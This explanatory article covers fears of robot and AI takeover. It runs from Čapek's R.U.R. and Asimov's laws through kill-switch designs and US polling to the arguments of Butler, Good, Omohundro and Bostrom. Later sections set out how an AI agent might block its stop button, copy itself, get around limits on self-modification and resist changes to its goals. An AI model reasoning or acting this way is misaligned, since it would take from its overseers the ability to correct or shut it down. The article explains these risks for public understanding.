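# Fears that robots will outgrow and replace humans, and plans to shut them down

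## What people fear from intelligent robots, and what they propose to do

A robot takeover is a hypothetical future in which intelligent machines surpass humans and then dominate, replace or desert them. Most people know the idea from fiction, but the novelist Samuel Butler and the mathematician Alan Turing both argued that something like it could happen, and pollsters find that many people worry about it. Those who take it seriously usually propose a kill switch, which is any mechanism that lets people quickly stop a machine or an AI system. Whether a kill switch would help depends on what goes wrong, and "takeover" can mean several different things.

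### Four outcomes that people run together

Machines may outgrow humans in ability. They may rebel, either by refusing human orders or by using force against people. They may displace humans, who then lose their work, resources or power to machines, with or without hostility. Or they may abandon humans, by ceasing to serve them or by leaving. These outcomes can occur together or separately.

Machines have already surpassed humans in some narrow fields. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and this has not led to a rebellion. Rebellion also does not require a superior mind. In Aberystwyth University's account of Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature turns violent because its maker runs away and leaves it to cope alone, which has little to do with its intelligence.

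Machines can displace people by following instructions to the letter. Aberystwyth University also discusses Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which humanoid robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They take these orders literally and are prepared to permanently tranquilize or lobotomize people for the sake of general happiness. In Isaac Asimov's milder "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines run the Earth and make human conflicts avoidable, and according to EBSCO's summary, they make themselves indispensable in the process.

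Shelley's creature proposes to abandon humankind. It asks Victor Frankenstein for a mate so that the two can live far from people, and it kills his friend and his bride only after he breaks his promise and destroys the mate. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes a society that depends entirely on machines, which then break down. People would be in much the same position if machines left of their own accord.

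A kill switch is meant to stop robots that rebel. It does nothing for people whose machines have already stopped serving them. It is also poorly suited to keeping robots from replacing humans, because people who have handed their work to machines need those machines to keep running.

### *R.U.R.* and the "Frankenstein complex"

Much of the popular picture of robots goes back to *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. It introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labor of serfs, as the technology analyst John Jordan explains in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. In the play, a factory on a remote island makes robots from artificial living matter rather than metal, mixing the ingredients for a thousand at a time in a trough.

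The catastrophe in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (English version, 1923) arrives in stages. When the play opens, the robots already surpass people in many respects and are perfectly docile. Sulla, a robot typist, knows four languages. When the general manager, Domin, orders her dissection to convince a visitor that she is a machine, she does not object. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent per hour, food included. Alquist, the company's builder, warns that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but expects the robots to produce so much that poverty disappears.

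Ten years later, people have stopped having children. Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, says that the robots have made humans superfluous. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that these soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. All this happens before the robots revolt, and Jordan observes that humans in the play were already doomed by then.

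Gall secretly alters a few hundred robots at the request of Helena, Domin's wife, who hopes that robots a little more like people will not hate people. One of the altered robots, Radius, tells her that he wants to be master over people, and he later leads the robots in an uprising. The rebels issue a handbill ordering robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

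The besieged managers disagree about the cause. Gall blames the alterations he made to some of the robots. Busman, who runs the business side, replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots, which the company kept raising because customers kept ordering more. A more careful design would have saved everyone if Gall is right, but would only have delayed the disaster if Busman is.

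Čapek wrote the play against mechanization after the First World War, and it is not evidence about real machines. He summed up his theme for a London paper: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* treats the play as the prototype for many later stories and films in which inventors lose control of what they have made.

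Asimov, a biochemist by training, read many of those stories in the 1930s and got bored with them. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, quoted by the University of Michigan, he complains of a "dull hundred-times-told tale" of robots destroying their creators. He called the attitude behind it the "Frankenstein complex", which he defined as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He argued that the makers of robots would build in safeguards, just as knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves.

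Asimov imagined safeguards called the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in a 1942 story. According to EBSCO, the magazine editor John W. Campbell had derived them from Asimov's earlier stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole and takes precedence over the other three. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) dates it to 1985.

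Under Asimov's laws, a robot must obey an order to shut down unless it expects a human to come to harm once it is off. The Second Law requires obedience and ranks above self-preservation, but the First Law ranks above both and forbids the robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that expects such harm therefore has a duty to stay on, and the Zeroth Law extends this duty to anything the robot believes to be bad for humanity.

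Asimov's laws also have more basic problems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that "harm" is hard to define. A home robot that keeps its owner indoors to avoid traffic might expose them to other harm, and a medicine may hurt some patients who would also be hurt by going without it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) adds that the laws work only if programmers are willing and able to install them and the machine cannot bypass them by itself. Installing them is difficult today. In Asimov's stories, the laws are part of each robot's foundational programming, as Deseret News (2026) puts it, but developers train current AI systems on large numbers of examples and do not write their behavior line by line.

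Asimov drew plots from the ambiguities in his three laws for decades, yet he also wrote that he had convinced himself the laws were "both necessary and sufficient for human safety" (quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*). He still expected people to fear robots, and some of that fear is reasonable. In his *I, Robot* (1950), labor unions oppose robots because robots compete for human jobs, and a robot can take someone's job without breaking any of the three laws.

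### Robots, agents and models

Čapek and Asimov wrote about machines with bodies, but much of the present worry concerns software. A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world with some independence from its operator. An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, and it may have no body. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers in computer files, produced by training, and a company can build a chatbot, an agent or a robot's controls on top of it.

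An operator can stop a robot by cutting its power, because it has only one body. An AI model may run as many copies at once, on computers in several countries, with each copy controlling its own agent. Switching off one computer stops only the copies running on it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run them, its maker cannot recall the copies and probably does not know how many there are.

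Mixed cases are even harder, such as a warehouse robot that takes its instructions from a model in a distant data center. Pressing the robot's stop button halts its arm but leaves the model running. Shutting down the data center may halt every robot that depends on it, including those that were behaving well.

### Where a stop can act

Proposals for stopping machines can be grouped by where the stop acts. The simplest acts on the machine itself through a button, like the emergency stops on industrial robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google's DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the idea to software. According to Big Think's *AI Killswitch*, the paper says that a human operator may occasionally have to press a "big red button" to stop a harmful series of actions. A button is cheap and easy to understand, but it needs an alert person within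 reach.

An internal cut-off, or kill chip, shuts the robot down when it detects a dangerous state, so no person has to do it. The physicist Michio Kaku has recommended such a chip. Its designers must decide beforehand which states count as dangerous and find a way to detect them, which raises the same problem as defining "harm."

Remote disabling stops a machine from a distance, either by sending a signal or by withholding a permission the machine needs to run. The noon whistle in Čapek's factory is a primitive version, since the robots work until someone blows it. At the end of the second act, the whistle blows at the wrong hour as the robots' signal to attack. A remote stop is only as safe as the control over who can send it, and it fails if the machine is out of range or no longer responds to it.

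Other proposals would disable electrical equipment across a whole area. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that induces damaging voltages in electronics, and a nuclear explosion high above the ground would spread one over a very large region. Cutting the electricity supply is a milder option. These methods don't require the robot's cooperation, but they would affect hospital ventilators as well as rogue robots. They could also disable people's own defenses. In *R.U.R.* the managers hold off the robots for a while by running twelve hundred volts through the garden railing, but they are defeated once the power station falls.

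A shutdown button affects only its user but depends heavily on the machine's good behavior, while an electromagnetic pulse does not depend on the machine's behavior but harms everyone in the area.

People need a fallback plan in case they cannot shut the machines down or have to live without them. Domin plans to sail away with the only written instructions for making robots, on a gunboat he orders six months before the revolt. The robots cannot reproduce, and the best of them last about twenty years, so he expects to dictate terms within a month. But when he needs the ship, robots have occupied it, and Helena has burned the instructions in the hope of closing the factory. Without the instructions, the robots do slowly die out. A year later they report that eight million of them have died, that they cannot make any more, and that none will be left within twenty years. By then they have searched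 the whole world for surviving humans and found only Alquist.

### What any shutdown requires

Any type of shutdown works only if people recognize the danger, someone orders the shutdown in time, the machine does not prevent it, and it reaches every copy.

Warning signs can be hard to recognize. The managers in Čapek's R.U.R. had known for years that a robot would occasionally throw down whatever it was holding and gnash its teeth. They took this "Robot's Cramp" for a mechanical fault and sent each affected robot to the stamping mill, where the factory destroyed its defective goods, without seeing what the cases had in common.

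*Safely Interruptible Agents* addresses how to keep a machine from preventing people from stopping it. If interruptions get in the way of its task, an agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid or block the button used to stop it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A system has to be corrigible before an emergency, because people can't count on making it so once it resists.

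The more robots there are, the harder it is to shut them all down. One of the managers in Čapek's play R.U.R. reckons that the robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one and that a hundredth of them would be enough to win. Software is even harder to shut down, because a single surviving copy may be able to start new ones.

A shutdown also depends on someone being willing to order it. A strict rule requires Radius to be sent to the stamping mill to be destroyed after his attack, but Helena feels sorry for him and writes a note to save him. No one stops robot production either. Universities petition to limit it, but the shareholders refuse, and governments demand more robots to strengthen their armies. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Gall answers that no one has the courage. He says people would stone such a man to death because it is more convenient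 to let the robots do the work.

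## How many people fear it, and what exactly they fear

Depending on the poll, roughly a quarter to three-quarters of Americans say AI might wipe out humanity, partly because polls word the question differently. Fear of losing work to machines is more common and varies less from poll to poll. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have measured the fear since at least 2015.

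### The first measurements

In the spring of 2015, Chapman University in California asked a random sample of 1,541 American adults how much they feared each of 88 things. Four of them involved intelligent machines. *America's Top Fears 2015* reports that 28.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of robots replacing the workforce, 25.8 percent of trusting AI to do work, 23.9 percent of robots and 22.2 percent of AI in general. For comparison, 58 percent feared government corruption and 33 percent feared reptiles.

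Researchers later combined the four answers into a single score for "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence", running from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The item on robots read "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions." The average score was 1.93, and about 26 percent of the sample scored as afraid or very afraid. People who feared one of the four things usually feared the others too, so the answers behaved statistically much like a single fear. In 2015, the public barely distinguished robots from computer programs, or machines that act on their own from machines that take jobs.

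Women, older people, and people with less education or lower incomes were more afraid, but all these traits together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in fear. People who watched a lot of science fiction were also slightly more afraid. Other fears were better predictors. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment. A correlation of 0.23 is weak, and means that fear of unemployment accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in fear of robots and AI.

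Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) used a looser definition and found a larger group. It counted more than a third of participants as "technophobes", a label that also covered fear of technology people do not understand. These results are dated, because they come from a time when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

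### Losing work to machines

Chapman University now asks about AI instead of robots in its survey of fears. In *The Complete List of Fears 2025*, 49.2 percent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. This fear ranked 17th of 67, about level with credit card fraud (48.8 percent) and well below corrupt government officials (69.1 percent). The list had no item about machines rebelling.

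The figure a year earlier was 46.8 percent, according to Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024). The 2.4-point difference could easily be due to chance in surveys of this size, so it may not be a real increase. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists the change in this item as "N/A".

The rise since 2015 is much larger, at about 20 points, but some of it probably has nothing to do with machines. Over the same decade, fear of corrupt officials also rose by 11 points and fear of being unemployed by 21. Chapman had also changed the wording from robots to AI and hired a different polling company.

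Chapman's latest survey reached 1,221 adults between April 7 and 21, 2026, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. It found that 51.9 percent feared AI harming the political process and 49.7 percent feared it hurting the economy. Both fears were in the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI replacing humans at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* wrongly describes 2026 as the first year with questions about AI, which Chapman had already asked about in 2015.

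More people expect job losses than say they fear them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026 and found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup (2026) asked about the next 10 years and found 79 percent, up from 73 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded the steepest rise, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

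*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a lower figure. Of 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July, 58 percent expected AI to affect employment and jobs negatively over 10 years. Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 23 percent did. Some of them might have predicted fewer jobs if asked Gallup's question.

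People worry much less about their own jobs than about human jobs in general. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 76 percent of those asked were very or somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 36 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or salary cut. YouGov (2025) reports 35 percent for the second question in both July 2023 and June 2025. In the 2026 poll, 2 percent said they had lost a job, hours or pay because AI took over some of their work, and 74 percent knew of nobody who had.

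### The end of the human race

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. It polls volunteers from an online panel and weights their answers to match the population. The late 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, and the others come from YouGov's own publications.

| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
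|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | YouGov |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | YouGov |

Concern was about as common in the spring of 2026 as it had been three years earlier, after a dip in between. The share who were *very* concerned was 19 and 18 percent in the two 2023 polls and 18 percent in 2026. AI systems improved greatly over that period, so public concern has not simply risen with their abilities.

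YouGov ran the second 2023 poll because people had criticized the first. Just before asking about AI ending humanity, the first poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened respondents. YouGov explains that the new version dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about risks later. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, let people answer that AI could not possibly end it, and listed eight other possible causes. Ten percent chose "impossible", but total concern was the same.

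The order of the questions therefore made little difference, but naming a cause raised concern. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any causes, and 43 percent were concerned. Later in the same poll, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about it ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

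AI ranked fifth of the nine causes on YouGov's list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes, so people evidently need very little conviction to tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned".

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, compared with YouGov's figure of 45 percent in the spring. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much less definite than saying that AI will end the human race. YouGov also recorded 18 percent as "not sure", while nearly everyone in Quinnipiac's poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to about 54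 percent, which closes a third of the gap. News may account for some of the rest, because Quinnipiac published its poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

Headlines can widen the differences further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The headline's majority includes the people who saw a moderate risk, and without them the total is 37 percent.

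### The puzzle of the Yahoo poll

Some Americans seem to expect AI to destroy humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in late October 2025, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. But 61 percent said the same of the statement "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence." The two shares add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of respondents must have rated both statements likely.

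Both statements could be true. A government might put a fairly stupid AI system in charge of nuclear weapons, or terrorists might use one to help make a disease.

Another pair of answers in the same poll is harder to reconcile. 63 percent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. At least 24 percent must have agreed both with this and with the claim that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Some of them may have had a consistent picture in mind, such as a machine that is less intelligent than people overall but too fast or too complicated to manage, but probably not all of them did.

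A simpler explanation is that people rated each of the poll's statements separately and did not have to choose between them. Someone who has no idea whether AI will surpass humans can reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely". The statement about intelligence also contains two claims, and people who agreed with the first, that AI will continue to improve, may have paid less attention to the second.

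Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The results fit this explanation well, since each statement, hopeful or frightening, got between 53 and 64 percent. Besides the three statements already mentioned, 64 percent thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 60 percent that it will help solve problems like curing cancer.

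YouGov got a very different answer in the spring of 2026 when it asked directly how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already was, 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely, and only 27 percent thought it unlikely. The Yahoo poll therefore doesn't show that most Americans believe machines will remain inferior.

People's answers also depend on what they take "intelligent" to mean. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 citizens, 44 percent thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge, and 18 percent thought it was worse. For questions requiring creativity, 25 percent thought it was better and 37 percent worse. The word "AI" may matter too. When YouGov asked 2,177 citizens in February and March 2026 whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19 percent answered that this had already happened,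 nearly twice the share that gave this answer about AI a month later. Some of them may have been thinking of ordinary computers.

These problems make it hard to track opinion over time, which requires asking the same question year after year. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on AI is rare. It names two YouGov series among the few exceptions, one on workers' fear of automation and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. According to YouGov, the number of Americans who think computers are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022.

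### Revolt, misuse and dependence

A person who fears that AI will end humanity may be thinking of a robot revolt or of a war that people fight with AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A kill switch could deal with a rogue agent but would be of little use against a human attacker who controls the switch.

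Psychologists have also begun to separate fear of a revolt from fear of losing work. One questionnaire, given to 1,151 adults and published in 2025, measures "job-replacement anxiety" and "cybernetic-revolt fear" as two of nine dimensions of people's response to AI. The 2015 survey could not separate the two because it had no question about an uprising.

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45 percent of respondents were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 18 percent were very concerned about it ending the human race.

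At least as many people worry about gradually giving up control as worry about jobs. In the same poll, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 77 percent about people becoming more dependent on technology. Of the concerns covered in these polls, dependence is the closest to the fear that machines will abandon humans.

Robots in warehouses and automated voices on customer-service lines no longer alarm many people, and the fear has shifted towards jobs that seem to belong to humans. People are particularly reluctant to hand over moral decisions. In YouGov's poll, almost two-thirds of respondents had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. When asked whom they trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53 percent chose U.S. military leaders and 3 percent chose the military's AI systems.

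### Who worries, and how lasting the worry is

In 2015, older people were only very slightly more afraid of robots and AI than younger people. Young people are now much more worried about extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. Part of this gap is not specific to AI, because young adults were also more concerned about asteroids and alien invasions.

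Younger adults have become more worried about AI in daily life. Pew found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it in June 2026, up from 39 percent two years earlier. Among all adults, the share was 52 percent, the same as in 2023.

Polls disagree about whether people who use AI fear it less. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, against 37 percent of those who never did. Chapman found the opposite pattern for a different fear in 2026. According to Gazzetta, 46 percent of weekly users feared AI harming the political process, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. The people who use AI changed a great deal between the two surveys, as the tools spread from enthusiasts to the general public. Neither poll shows whether using AI changes people's fears or whether people with certain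 fears are more inclined to use it.

Annenberg questioned the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July 2026 to find out how firmly they held their opinions. Their two answers about whether AI's effect on the country would be good or bad correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. This suggests a fairly stable attitude, though many individuals changed their answers. The share expecting a negative effect went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months, so people do change their minds on a concrete local issue even when their general view of AI remains stable. Annenberg did not ask about extinction or revolt, and these fears may be less stable.

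In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared three surveys from 27 European Union countries between 2012 and 2017, with 80,396 respondents in all. The surveys covered attitudes to robots in general, not fear of a takeover specifically, and they ended well before the present AI systems appeared. The American figures may not hold elsewhere.

Polls can measure how common a worry is and, if repeated, whether it lasts, but not whether it is justified, because most respondents have no special knowledge of how AI systems fail. Expert forecasts have their own problems, but they at least come from people who have studied the subject.

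### From worry to action

Few people who take the danger seriously treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25 percent who expected extinction but didn't name AI may not really believe it will happen, or they may think voting can't do anything about it.

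Support for slowing AI down is broad. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments for either side, 61 percent when YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60 percent when it also included critics' objections. An earlier poll, taken shortly after the technology leaders published their letter, used the second wording and found 69 percent support. The timing seems to have affected support more than the arguments did.

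By September 2026, 47 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted American AI companies to slow down, the most popular of four options. Another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Both polls were about developing new systems, so they don't show how many people would accept switching off the ones they already use.

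## The argument that superior machines would displace or abandon humans

Several writers since 1863 have argued that machines can improve much faster than people, and that humans would then lose their work, their resources or their lives. In some versions of the argument, machines fight humans for control, while in others people gradually matter less without any conflict.

### Butler, Turing and Good

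In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. It describes machines as descending from simple ancestors such as the lever, with some shrinking as they develop, as watches did from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In its account, usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals.

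Butler concluded that humans are making their own successors and will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected this to be quite comfortable for humans. The machines would be free of jealousy and greed, and they would treat people kindly, but only because they would need people to feed, repair and build them. Butler conceded that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, but he did not say how they would treat people after that.

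He nevertheless proposed destroying every machine immediately. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that people were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke, and this last inference is too hasty. A city can't give up its sewers either, but we wouldn't call its residents slaves to them. Still, Butler had noticed that people who come to depend on machines can lose the option of shutting them down long before any machine resists.

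Alan Turing took up the idea in two BBC broadcasts in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reproduces the main passages. In one broadcast, Turing said that a machine able to think at all might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He thought this would almost certainly happen within a thousand years if it happened at all. In the other broadcast, he expected machines to overtake people soon after they began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

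Turing did not explain how cleverer machines would take charge, or why turning off the power would no longer stop them. He also may not have seen this outcome as a disaster. Gonçalves reads the broadcasts as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs and status, and suggests that Turing really believed in such machines and hoped they would spread power more widely.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, described how machines could outgrow humans in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the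 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

This condition is hard to meet because people would have to follow the machine's advice on controlling it before they had control of it, and a machine that was not docile could give advice that did not work. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

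Good considered two objections to the intelligence explosion. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, one far more intelligent than a man would probably cost only about twice as much. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself.

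Neither answer addresses the possibility that improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains then never total more than 20 percent. If every generation instead improves on its predecessor by 10 percent, capability rises more than tenfold after 25 generations. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine is consistent with both cases.

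In 1965, Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, though he admitted that the human race might become redundant. But according to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction". He now thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. This reason concerns how people behave, so he could have held it without changing his views about machines.

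### The argument as a series of steps

Put together from these writers and their successors, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build machines that far surpass them in all intellectual work, including the design of machines.
2. Companies and states will build them even if many people think it dangerous, because each fears falling behind the others.
3. High intelligence does not by itself make a machine care about humans, and developers do not know how to make sure that it does.
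4. Whatever goals the machines have, energy, materials and computers will help achieve them, and so will staying switched on.
5. People will not stop or correct the machines in time, either because the machines outmaneuver them or because people have come to depend on them.
6. Machines will therefore end up with the resources and power that humans now have, and humans will keep only what the machines leave them.

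Writers who expect a conflict need the whole argument. Those who expect a peaceful displacement don't need most of its claims about the machines' goals, because they think economic and political competition would displace humans even if every machine followed its instructions.

### Conflict: why almost any goal might be dangerous

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He presented the argument in a talk in Memphis that March, using the example of a robot that only plays chess, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

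Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A chess robot can't play any more games once someone turns it off, so plans in which it stays on score better. Plans in which it copies itself onto other computers and acquires more resources also score better. Omohundro thinks the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even if it didn't fear death or dislike people.

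For example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and puts the chance that its owner will turn it off tomorrow at 1 percent. That risk means an average loss of 10 games, so disabling the switch is worthwhile if it takes only as long as five games. If its designers subtracted 50 games from its score for touching the switch, it would leave the switch alone. But if the robot expected to win a million more games, the same risk would mean an average loss of 10,000, and the penalty would be far too small.

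Omohundro was also pessimistic about restricting such a system. If its designers forbid it to change its own code, a capable system may try to get around the ban, for example by building a second program to do what it cannot do itself. It would also protect its goal. A system that loves books would resist being altered to burn them, because burning books is bad by its present standards.

It is not obvious that real systems would pursue a goal so consistently, but Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why they might. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove them, until it behaves like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts much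 of this but limits a related claim about beliefs. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) points out that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them, and that removing every incoherence takes effort.

Bostrom's paper bases the argument on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. An enormously intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses this definition to answer the objection that a truly intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. A machine could have that skill without any grasp of morality, even if there are moral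 truths that would move a fully rational being.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It implies that superior machines could lack the good character that Butler found reassuring, but it gives no reason to expect them to have a bad one. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not address how easy it would be in practice to give a machine any particular goal.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some things help with such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but few would say they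 have a drive to do it.

His account of self-preservation matters for any kill switch. An agent with a future goal usually has a reason to survive to pursue it. But software can copy itself, so a software agent may have very little reason to preserve one particular copy. It would have more reason to ensure that some system with the same goal kept running. Such an agent might let people switch off the machine in front of them and still resist any attempt to change its goals or delete all its copies.

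A machine with a modest goal may still keep using more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but the agent keeps testing as long as it has nothing better to do and the tests use up nothing it values. If each test carried a small penalty, the agent would stop at some point.

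Bostrom adds other limits. An agent without advanced technology may find that acquiring more resources takes too much effort, and an agent with powerful rivals has to consider how they will react. An agent's other goals may also outweigh its reason to do something. He therefore concludes that a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while cooperation brings it more digits, but would turn on them if destroying them would bring more. Its earlier good behavior would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

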